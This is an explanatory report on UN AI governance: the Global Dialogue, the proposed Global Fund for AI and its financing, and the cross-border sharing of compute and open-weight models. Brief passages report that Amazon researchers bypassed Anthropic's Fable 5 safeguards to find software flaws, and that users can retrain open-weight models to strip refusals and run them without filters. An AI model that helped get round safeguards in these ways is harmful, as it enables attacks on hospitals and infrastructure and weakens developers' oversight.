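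The 8 July meeting had the opposite imbalance. Civil society, academic and UN bodies ran it, and only 19 of its 180 participants represented governments. Its discussion groups concluded that the UN had created places to exchange views but had not shown how those views affect outcomes. Some participants described their inclusion as symbolic.

Aneja and Gupta also object to the substance of the dialogue. They argue that it treated a lack of AI as a problem and more AI as the solution, without addressing who profits when AI spreads or whether it works in development projects. They add that it rarely named the companies and governments responsible for particular harms. In their view, many of these harms are already well documented, so more discussion adds little, and the UN should move on to compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits.

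The critics' first point also applies to the summary, which gives capacity a prominent place. Their demand for enforcement is harder to meet, because the same governments that kept binding powers out of the 2025 resolution would have to agree to it, and the dialogue has no authority to add powers that the Assembly withheld. They also complain that AI in war was hardly mentioned, but the same resolution limits the dialogue to non-military uses. They describe the United States as absent, but a White House adviser spoke in Geneva, though other countries sent ministers.

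*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the dialogue has legitimacy because every country can take part, but that this also makes it hard to get beyond what the least willing country accepts. The G7 can agree on more because it leaves most countries out.

### New York in May 2027

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The new co-chairs, in office since 16 October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 inhabitants. South Korea is home to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the memory that AI chips need.

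The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, the co-chairs of the first, because they must consult governments on common understandings about AI governance. States could accept a summary as the co-chairs' own opinion, but they will read common understandings more carefully. Companies and civil society can try to persuade governments beforehand, but the resolution describes the consultations themselves as intergovernmental.

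The Assembly has scheduled only one more session of the dialogue, while the Scientific Panel's members have three-year terms. If governments do not extend the dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, the panel will go on publishing reports without a UN meeting dedicated to discussing them.

Nobody yet knows who will lead the UN by then. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by early December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*. In the latest, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had encouraging votes from 11 of the 15 members, more than the nine she would need. But two of the four members against her were permanent members, and either could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against,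 and only one of those five came from a permanent member.

Grynspan heads UNCTAD, the agency that publicised the 118-country figure. In a debate between six candidates in July, she called for AI to spread faster to keep digital divides from growing, as Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports. Her position is close to the governments' ranking in the submissions. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who runs the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that an equivalent agency for AI would be difficult because so many developers build models. He preferred a platform on which they and others could agree on rules of behaviour. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana spoke about young people's fears for their jobs. Nusseibeh entered the race too late for the debate.

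The Secretary-General has no vote in the dialogue, but his office helps to run its secretariat, and he can propose new ideas to governments. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an initiative on AI's environmental impact and the Global Fund for AI at the Geneva meeting. A successor could push these proposals or drop them. If the Council is still divided in January, a caretaker with little authority to ask governments for money may have to manage them.

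## The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres wants $1 billion to $3 billion to help the countries with the least AI capability build and run some AI of their own. The Advisory Body suggested such a fund in 2024, and in response governments asked him to study ways to pay for one. He set out his design in July 2025 in the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). The fund would give countries money and equipment, which neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can do. In early December 2026 it was still a proposal.

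### Five tiers and a minimum for the lowest

Guterres divides countries into five tiers according to their computing power, data, skilled workers, foreign partnerships, national AI strategy and digital economy. Each tier has a route to the next and a likely source of money.

| Tier | What countries have | Main steps to the next tier | Likely money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, little organised data, usually no AI strategy | A national AI centre and a basic supply of compute, data, skills and reusable models | Taxes, charity and aid |
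| 1, "AI experimenters" | Some compute in universities or ministries, pilots in health, education and farming | More compute, and projects in a few priority sectors | Taxes, charity and aid |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster, stronger universities, first start-ups | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, legal safeguards | Charity, development banks and private investors together |
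| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use in business and public services, stable energy and internet | Advanced hardware, frontier research and the skills to train large models | Charity, development banks and private investors together |
| 4, "AI developers" | Their own large models and a great deal of compute | None | Private shares and loans |

Private investors avoid tiers 0 and 1 because the likely return is too low for the risk, so Guterres wants the fund to start there. He does not name the countries in each tier, but he expects most of those in tiers 0 and 1 to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. These three overlapping categories cover 92 UN members. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all member states.

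Rwanda is probably in tier 1. The fund would serve tier 0 first and tier 1 "as appropriate", so Rwanda might have to wait behind a country that has done less to prepare. Whoever assigns the tiers would have considerable influence over which countries get money, and Guterres does not specify who that would be.

To leave tier 0, a country would need what he calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This means enough skills, compute, data and models to experiment safely, plus a national strategy and partners abroad. Ministries could then try out AI in public services, and officials could write laws with some understanding of the technology. Universities could train specialists and give them a reason to stay. Diplomats could join negotiations on AI standards with technical advice from home.

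Guterres expects this minimum to be about the same in every country at first, whatever its population. But he doesn't say how many chips, engineers or datasets it requires, so it is hard to tell whether $3 billion would be enough.

### Who would decide how to spend it

A steering committee would guide the fund's operations. Its members would be donors, UN agencies and "other stakeholders", including representatives of the recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess each investment. An advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Guterres wants the fund to publish its contributions and decisions, report on its results every year and close once it has met its goals.

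The proposal does not specify the number of seats on the committee or the voting rule, which would determine how much power recipients have. If the committee had five donors, three UN agencies and two recipients, and decided by simple majority, the donors would need only one more vote to win. UN agencies could also have a conflict of interest, because they might hope to run some of the projects they were voting on.

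Guterres offers as a model the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, whose voting rules are much clearer. Its board has 20 votes, split equally between two groups. In the first group, donor governments have eight votes, private companies share one and foundations share one. In the second, governments of developing countries have seven votes, and charities from rich countries, charities from poor countries and people living with the diseases have one each. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present in each group, so any four of the ten members in either group can block it.

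On the health fund's board, companies have one vote in 20, and donors cannot simply outvote recipients. A similar board would give poor countries real power over the AI fund's money, though not over AI itself. Guterres recommends a board with "balanced representation" when he discusses the health fund, but his outline of the AI fund's steering committee does not guarantee it. Even with equal votes, donors could give less when they disliked a decision.

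The health fund has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year. The largest sum Guterres has proposed for AI is roughly what the health fund spends in a year. The United States has been the health fund's largest donor, but it voted against the UN's AI panel and seems unlikely to be the largest donor to an AI fund.

Guterres would also like to copy the health fund's system of payment by results. The fund releases money as countries meet agreed targets, such as the number of patients on treatment. National committees design the programmes, outside experts review them and an inspector general looks for misuse.

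AI capability is harder to measure than the number of patients. Guterres cites a German training programme for officials and reports that over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It is unclear how an individual official implements a national strategy, or whether any of the strategies worked. If the AI fund paid for results like this, governments might produce many strategies without gaining much AI capability. Payment by results could also penalise tier 0 countries, whose ministries are the most likely to miss a deadline.

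### Who would pay, and why

Guterres wants most of the fund's money to come from government and charity grants. A donor government might give to win goodwill at the UN or customers for its own technology companies. A charity might see AI as a cheaper way to improve health or schools. He also appeals to self-interest, arguing that neglected regions will become new markets once they have basic AI capability.

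He made this case to companies at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, where he set the target at $3 billion. According to the UN's text of his speech, this was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. The sum is small by the industry's standards, since the largest American cloud and internet companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, or $3 billion about every day and a half. But a company that gives nothing can sell to the new customers as easily as one that gives $100 million, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

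**Contributions on transactions.** A group of large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". They would do so for their reputation or in the hope of avoiding a compulsory tax, and might pass the cost on to customers.

Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. Over four years, that is $1.5 trillion or $7.5 trillion a year. AI companies alone could not raise enough. At 0.05%, the leading developers' combined revenue of about $70 billion a year would produce only $35 million. The scheme would therefore also need to include online shops, app stores and payment services.

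The effect of such small percentages would depend on the business, though Guterres writes that customers and shareholders would hardly notice them. A software company that donated 0.05% of its sales would lose 5 cents of every $100 it earned. A payment company that handled a $100 purchase for a 25-cent fee would also owe 5 cents, which is a fifth of its revenue from that purchase. Payment companies would probably refuse unless the group based their contributions on fees instead of the value of purchases.

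Guterres takes encouragement from the airline ticket levy that helps to pay for Unitaid, a global health agency. The levy has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, and at that rate raising $3 billion would take around 23 years. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that France and the other countries with the levy require airlines to collect it, so no airline can save money by opting out. The UN's proposal also asks for a small percentage, but without a legal duty to pay. Guterres suggests similar donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, which could also save money by opting out.

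**Development bonds.** Donor governments could promise yearly payments for many years, and a body such as the World Bank could sell bonds backed by those promises. Investors would provide the money immediately, and taxpayers in the donor countries would repay them with interest. If donors promised $50 million a year for 20 years and investors wanted 4% interest, the bonds would raise about $680 million. The donors would pay $1 billion in total, so getting the money early would cost them $320 million. A finance minister might still agree, because later governments would pay most of the bill.

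The precedent is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which has raised more than $8 billion since 2006 for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The facility sells bonds backed by donors' legally binding pledges, which last 10 to 20 years. According to the United Nations, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

Borrowing suits vaccines well because a child vaccinated today may be protected for decades. Guterres thinks AI bonds would be particularly suitable for data centres, but AI chips become outdated in about five years. Donors who bought chips with a 20-year bond in 2027 would still be paying for them in 2047, long after the chips were outdated. Bonds make more sense for buildings, power lines and training, whose benefits last longer.

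**Debt relief.** A creditor government could cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. The creditor might agree if it already doubted that the debt would be repaid.

Suppose a country owes $100 million, of which its creditor expects to recover $60 million, and the creditor cancels the debt on condition that the country spends $100 million on AI. The creditor gives up the $60 million it expected but can announce $100 million of help. Guterres expects such swaps to provide "immediate fiscal relief", but this one tightens the country's budget, because it must spend $40 million more than it would have repaid. A swap helps the budget only if the required spending is less than the country would have repaid, or if it already planned to spend the money on AI. The country can pay local salaries in its own currency, but it needs dollars for imported chips,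 as it probably did for the debt.

Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants. This would stretch the donors' money, but recipients would have to repay the loans, and a tier 0 country cannot count on AI to earn enough to do so. Guterres acknowledges that options that depend on private returns will mostly have to wait until countries have the basic minimum.

### What $3 billion would buy

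Several rich countries, charities and regional groups have already announced money for AI. The largest promise to poor countries is a $60 billion African fund, proposed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Guterres warns that several of these announcements had no clear source of money. He calculates that even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from it or any other recent programme.

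A $3 billion fund split equally among those 48 states would give each $62.5 million, and a $1 billion fund would give each about $21 million. If the African money never arrived and the fund had to serve all 92 vulnerable countries, even $3 billion would give each only about $33 million.

The price of xAI's Colossus gives a rough idea of what $62.5 million could buy. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips, including the surrounding equipment. At that price a modest cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $35 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. The country would have $27.5 million left, or nearly $7 million a year for four years. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts around the clock and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power would cost about $2 million a year. The remaining $5 million a year would pay about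 100 engineers and teachers $50,000 each.

This would be a serious national AI centre. Its cluster would have only 0.5% as many chips as Colossus, so it could not train a frontier model, but it could run and adapt open-weight models for many clinics and schools. With $21 million, the country could not afford the cluster. It might buy 100 chips for $3.5 million, rent more when necessary and spend most of its money on people. Guterres recommends a similar approach for the lowest tiers, with a small amount of local compute and the rest from cloud services.

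An equal split between countries would give an island state of 10,000 people $6,250 per person and a landlocked country of 30 million about $2. This is defensible if every country needs one team that can test a model and advise the government, since the size of that team depends little on population. It is harder to defend if the aim is to provide AI services to as many poor people as possible.

The hardest part may be sustaining the computing clusters after the fund closes. Replacing a $35 million cluster every five years costs $7 million a year, on top of salaries and electricity. Guterres hopes that countries in tier 1 will find it easier to attract development loans. If they don't, the engineers may leave and the chips will become obsolete within a few years of the last grant.

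### Where the fund stands

No government, company or foundation seems to have publicly pledged money to the fund. In Delhi, Guterres said the UN General Assembly had encouraged his call for it, but the encouragement was faint. In the December 2025 *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments promised to build AI capability through "existing" UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms and asked UN agencies to create a fellowship for officials and researchers. The document's paragraphs on AI do not mention a global fund.

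Guterres said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that he would soon present recommendations for the Global Fund for AI (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). In late September, the news page of the UN's digital office still led with his call for the fund and listed no launch or contributions. On 23 November, with five weeks left in office, he told an AI safety summit in Barbados only that he had proposed such a fund, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (*UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

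The summit ended with an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capability in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It was one of many such appeals that year.

A vote in New York that week showed how difficult it may be to turn support into money. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Russia had written the draft, which calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The full Assembly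 was due to consider it in December. The 79 governments that voted for the draft cannot fill a voluntary fund if most of the countries with large aid budgets are opposed.

Those budgets are also shrinking. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) cites preliminary data showing that official development aid had its largest yearly fall on record. Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse" because members had left record sums unpaid. A voluntary fund would have its own account, so unpaid dues would not directly reduce its money. But the UN would struggle to spare staff to run it, and donors might hesitate to trust a new fund to an organisation that was running out of cash.

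The UN already has a much smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, for digital projects that include AI governance. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists total commitments of $8.6 million between the fund's launch in 2023 and March 2026. The twelve donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, and the largest single commitment was $2 million. Even the lower target for the Global Fund for AI is more than 100 times that total.

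Donors have money for AI in poor countries, but they often prefer to spend it themselves. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That would have met the UN's lower target. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have started an initiative called AI 10 Billion in five countries. A donor that runs its own programme chooses the countries and projects, and can take the credit, but recipients then have to apply to several donors with different rules. Guterres anticipated this and suggested a platform where funders would compare plans, avoid duplication and look for countries they had all missed. The platform would need very little money, so it might be easier to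 start than the fund.

### A network without a fund

One part of the plan, a training and research network, did go ahead. AI centres from several countries founded it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Its members plan to write a common curriculum, open up computing and data facilities and exchange researchers. The founding signatories included institutions from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and from much poorer countries such as Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea and Senegal. By late November, the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM.

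The network can work without a global fund because each member contributes what it already has. The UN therefore did not have to raise money first, but the better-equipped members decide what to offer. A centre in Guinea can ask for computing time, but it has no budget to buy it if no member offers it.

China has been especially active. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai prepared the network with partners from Senegal and India, and the university says the centre led the work of planning the temporary secretariat and drafting the detailed rules. Guterres said in July that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Fudan's list of signatories does not include the American institutions with the most expertise. If this continues, many officials in developing countries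 may learn about AI from Chinese teachers and on Chinese models.

### Would company money deepen dependence?

McNeil warns that if the fund did raise money, it might rely on the dominant technology companies for cash, computing power, models, experts and training materials. Poor countries would then use more AI, but the same companies would control the infrastructure it ran on.

Parts of the United Nations design support his case. Alongside the fund, Guterres proposes a service to match gifts in kind with countries that could use them. Companies would offer services, such as computing credits and courses in AI skills, at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Companies already see this as good for business. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South,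 according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Accepting free cloud credits can be expensive later. Suppose a cloud company gives a health ministry $2 million of credits a year for three years, and the ministry builds its patient advice service on the company's model. In the fourth year, the ministry has to pay. Moving to a competitor would cost $1 million in new software, tests and training, so the first company can charge up to $1 million more than the competitor that year without losing the contract. This kind of dependence might not show up in the fund's accounts, because Guterres wants the fund to report spending only as a total.

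Supporters of the fund can reply that cash creates much less dependence than credits. A ministry with $2 million in cash can choose its supplier and switch later. The fund could require open tenders, limit gifts in kind and favour open-weight models. Guterres already recommends open-source and shared models for countries with few resources. These rules would make the ministry less dependent on any one model developer or cloud provider, though it would probably still need Nvidia's chips.

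Much of what poor countries lack also does not belong to the large companies. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Scientific Panel found in November 2026 that countries can build AI capability without developing frontier models, and that systems for specific tasks have already brought benefits in health and agriculture. The panel adds that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well a model works in its own language. A ministry with good Kinyarwanda test questions could reject a poor model or demand a better one, whoever made it.

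Companies and investors have often neglected this work. Leading speech recognition systems make errors in less than 6% of cases in English but in more than 60% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. The article describes a paper in which the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman urge charities to pay for local-language data, independent testing and the people who keep a system running after a pilot ends. A global fund could pay for the same things, which would stay useful if a recipient country changed supplier.

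A tier 0 country that turned down company money would still depend on foreign AI. Its citizens already use foreign chatbots if they can get online, and its government has no means of testing them. Some AI capability, even on foreign equipment, would let officials find faults in these chatbots and negotiate better terms.

McNeil could accept all of this and still object that the companies would keep control of the infrastructure. He concedes that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute it, but he wants the UN at least to admit that it condemns concentration while promoting a model of development that reinforces it. He is right that the fund would not require any company to give up control of its models, chips or prices. Guterres designed the fund to spread capability, and recipients would gain a say only over its grants, and only if they had enough votes on the steering committee.

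Who paid for the fund would therefore largely determine how far it deepened dependence. If thirty governments gave $3 billion in cash, the fund could buy from any supplier. If governments gave $300 million and companies gave $2.7 billion in credits for their own services, the steering committee could spend nine tenths of the fund only on those companies' services. Falling aid budgets make the second case more likely.

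## Sharing computing power, models and data across borders

Companies and governments already share chips, models and data directly across borders, so a country doesn't have to wait for the Global Fund for AI to get them. They do this through cloud credits, pools of chips, open-weight models, and collections of text and speech in neglected languages. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) finds three motives for such efforts: to help poorer countries grow, to give them more control over their own technology, and to serve the interests of the states that lead in AI.

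These motives can conflict. A government that shares AI to win allies will want to be able to stop sharing it, while a country that wants control over its technology needs AI that nobody can take away.

| | Cloud credits | Compute pool | Open-weight model | Open language data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider gives up | Some revenue | Time on its chips | Control of every copy, and some revenue | Exclusive use of the data |
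| What the recipient can do | Use the company's models or rent its chips | Train, adapt and run models | Run and adapt the model anywhere | Train and test models in its own languages |
| Who decides | The company, subject to its government | The owners of the pool | The developer | Whoever collected the data |
| What the provider can withdraw | Everything | Future hours | Only future versions | Only future data |
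| Why the provider might keep sharing | Hope of future customers, reputation | Agreement among members, prestige | Wider use of its technology | Better AI for speakers of the language |

### Credits on a company's cloud

A cloud credit works like a voucher for a company's computing services. The recipient can spend it on bare chips, rented by the hour, or on a ready-made service with the company's own models and tools. Dennis and colleagues think that bare chips suit strong technical teams, while ready-made services let people concentrate on building an application. Bare chips also make it easier to switch providers, because engineers can install an open-weight model on them and later move it to another cloud.

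The company pays for the electricity, repairs and new chips, so credits are a cheap way for a small ministry to start. The ministry still has to pay engineers, prepare its data, keep a reliable internet connection and, once the credits run out, pay for the service.

Companies usually decide who gets credits and for how long. Governments can also subsidise access to their own companies' products. According to Dennis and colleagues, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised a total of nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023, or about $2 million a year, to help other countries buy American AI.

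Lower prices could help people whom no credit scheme covers. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was at least 21% of average income in low-income countries, which is at most $1,145 a year. Streaming companies already charge less in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI companies would cut prices very far, because some were losing money and customers in rich countries could pretend to live where the subscription is cheaper.

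A provider can increase, reduce or withdraw cloud access as needs change. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but they also warn that powerful states or companies could use shared AI to pressure weaker ones. In June 2026 a government ended access to two models against the wishes of the company that provided them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the American order. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks.

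Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the block covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans also lost access because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the British member of parliament Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The damage was probably small, because few hospitals could have built much on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's older models stayed online. An order covering all of the company's models would have been far more serious for any clinic that relied on them.

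In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, which officials could have used to find weaknesses in European software. The offer lapsed within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Americans also got their access back first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign users of Mythos had to wait for further talks between Anthropic and the government. A European Commission spokesman said on 1 July that the EU still hoped for access and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The US Commerce Department can reimpose the controls whenever it chooses.

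America's allies, including Britain and the EU, first lobbied for exemptions (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). At the G7 summit in France, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models (Reuters, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*).

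Such a scheme might give France reliable access, but it would do little for Rwanda unless the United States added it to the list. *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that access to American AI would become a privilege. The United Arab Emirates wanted a share in the decisions as well as the models. Omran Sharaf, one of its assistant foreign ministers, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

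Other politicians wanted to rely less on American systems. By then, 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 national AI projects, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. The European Commission had published a plan nine days before the order. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years as part of a €422 billion programme, but has not settled who will pay. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strong sovereignty standard. In India, business leaders proposed a national AI fund and wider use of open-source software, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* notes that no law or policy supported either idea.

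Most countries cannot afford anything like the European plan. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU pool its compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Poorer countries had been discussing pools of their own since at least the previous year.

### Compute pools

A compute pool is a stock of chips that many users share, and someone decides how many hours each user gets. Dennis and colleagues compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states jointly pay for equipment. They suggest allocating time by criteria such as users' location and whether their projects would help poorer countries.

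India has one of the largest public schemes. Its Press Information Bureau counts more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in a subsidised national facility. In March 2024, when the government approved about $1.2 billion for a wider AI programme, it planned for 10,000, according to the OECD. Users reach the chips through a government-supported cloud, according to W.Media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI*. The facility is meant for India's own start-ups and researchers, so other countries have no right to use it.

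India proposed an international version at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A working group that India chaired with Kenya and Egypt designed MAITRI, a voluntary platform for sharing compute, data and models. Each country could adapt the platform to its own laws and needs, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

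Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Rwanda, endorsed the summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They only "take note" of a voluntary charter for spreading access to compute and other AI resources. Diplomats use this phrase when they do not want to commit themselves, and the declaration does not oblige any country to share computing power with another.

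Shikoh Gitau, who runs an African technology company, told the summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has about 5% of that. She was negotiating with Italy and the UN Development Programme for 1.5 million hours, which would cover 60% of a year's needs.

The total of 2.5 million hours is surprisingly small. About 285 chips running nonstop could supply it in a year, and India's facility could do so in under three days. On a continent of some 1.5 billion people, this probably covers only researchers and companies with projects ready to start. A health service that used AI in every clinic would need far more.

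Real pools also stand idle some of the time. Suppose an African pool had 600 chips and used them half the time. At $35,000 each, the price for xAI's Colossus, the chips would cost $21 million. Replacing them every five years would cost $4.2 million a year, electricity up to $1.2 million and a staff of 20 about $1 million. A few donor governments could easily pay these costs. The $60 billion African fund was meant to build much larger infrastructure but has yet to take off, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*.

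Countries may find it harder to agree on how to share the computing time than on how to fund it. If 54 African countries split the 2.5 million hours equally, each would get about 46,000, enough to run five chips for a year. Sharing the hours according to demand would give Nigeria the most, because it ranks first on Gitau's index of demand for compute. But Nigeria scores less well on her measure of investment readiness, partly because its electricity supply is weak. A pool could solve this by placing the chips in a country with steady power and giving Nigerian teams remote access.

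Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian charities, said at the same session that the distance between India and Indonesia causes a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds, which makes it impractical for them to share chips. The delay would matter if one job were split between two sites, but hardly for a researcher who submits a job in the evening and collects the result the next day. Laws that require data to stay in the country are a more serious obstacle for hospitals and tax offices.

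Another danger is that nobody uses the chips. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned in New Delhi of "white elephant" data centres without suitable data, models or staff. Dennis and colleagues make a similar point about all AI resources. A large gift of chips, for example, is of little use to a country without engineers.

Countries could also buy compute together without owning a data centre. Speakers at the UN Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025) proposed a "Gavi for AI", modelled on the vaccine alliance. One group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would distribute the compute. Pooled orders might lower prices, but only if members trust the group that distributes the compute.

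A pool protects its members from an order against one model, because they can run any model they have a copy of. However, the government of the country that hosts the chips could cut off the other members, and the pool would still depend on American export policy for new chips.

### What open weights transfer

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model privately and retrain it on local examples, and no government can order the developer to take the copy back.

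The recipient of a model gets no chips, staff or promise of a next version. It usually gets no training data either, so it cannot easily find out what the developer taught the model to do or avoid.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free to download. Suppose a health ministry runs a large open-weight model on a server with eight chips. At the prices above, the server would cost $280,000, or $56,000 a year if it lasted five years. Electricity would add about $16,000 a year and three engineers $150,000, so staff would make up about two thirds of the yearly cost. A small model could run on much cheaper equipment, though it might give worse answers.

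In December 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, though on some tasks there is no gap. The American order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws.

Being a few months behind the newest models matters a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have one, but much less in a clinic. Google's Gemini-2 outscored the Rwandan doctors in the study by Rutunda and colleagues, and it is already several generations old. But a model with good general test scores can still be weak in particular languages, as Meditron is in Kinyarwanda.

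Chinese models are also cheap to rent. Sureka, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about one sixtieth as much as Anthropic's models in June. At the time, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models. Its users can easily switch models, so the ranking reflects price more than it reflects what banks or hospitals use.

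Relying on these releases also creates dependence, though a milder one than relying on an American cloud. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a ministry could keep using its copy of Kimi for years, but the copy would slowly fall behind newer models. The ministry would also have to check the model for political bias, since Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on sensitive subjects. A ministry that used a DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's own servers would lose most of the advantage of open weights, because DeepSeek or the Chinese government could cut off its access.

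China's government seems to see open models as a way to gain influence. In Shanghai in July, it released a plan for international AI cooperation that covers computing and open ecosystems, according to Tanner and colleagues. For now, poorer countries benefit from the competition for influence. They could protect themselves by testing several open-weight models, including European ones, and keeping their own data and test questions in a form that works with any of them.

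### The case against wider access

Many safety researchers think sharing powerful models is a mistake, whoever receives them. Nobody can recall published weights. If someone discovers a year after a model's release that it can help design a biological weapon, thousands of copies may already exist.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. With some skill and a modest number of chips, they can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They can also run it without the separate filters that companies use to block such requests, and the developer cannot see what they ask. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and applied it to every user of Fable. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

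This risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attack a hospital or a power grid. A group of 100,000 users would have about a one in ten chance of including such a person, while a group of 50 million would be expected to include 50, and one successful attack could be enough for a disaster. Attacks can also cross borders, and countries with few security experts would be among the easiest targets, so the people whom wider access is meant to help might suffer most.

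Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could intensify competition between developers. A company that expects rivals to catch up by using its methods may spend less time on safety tests before its next release.

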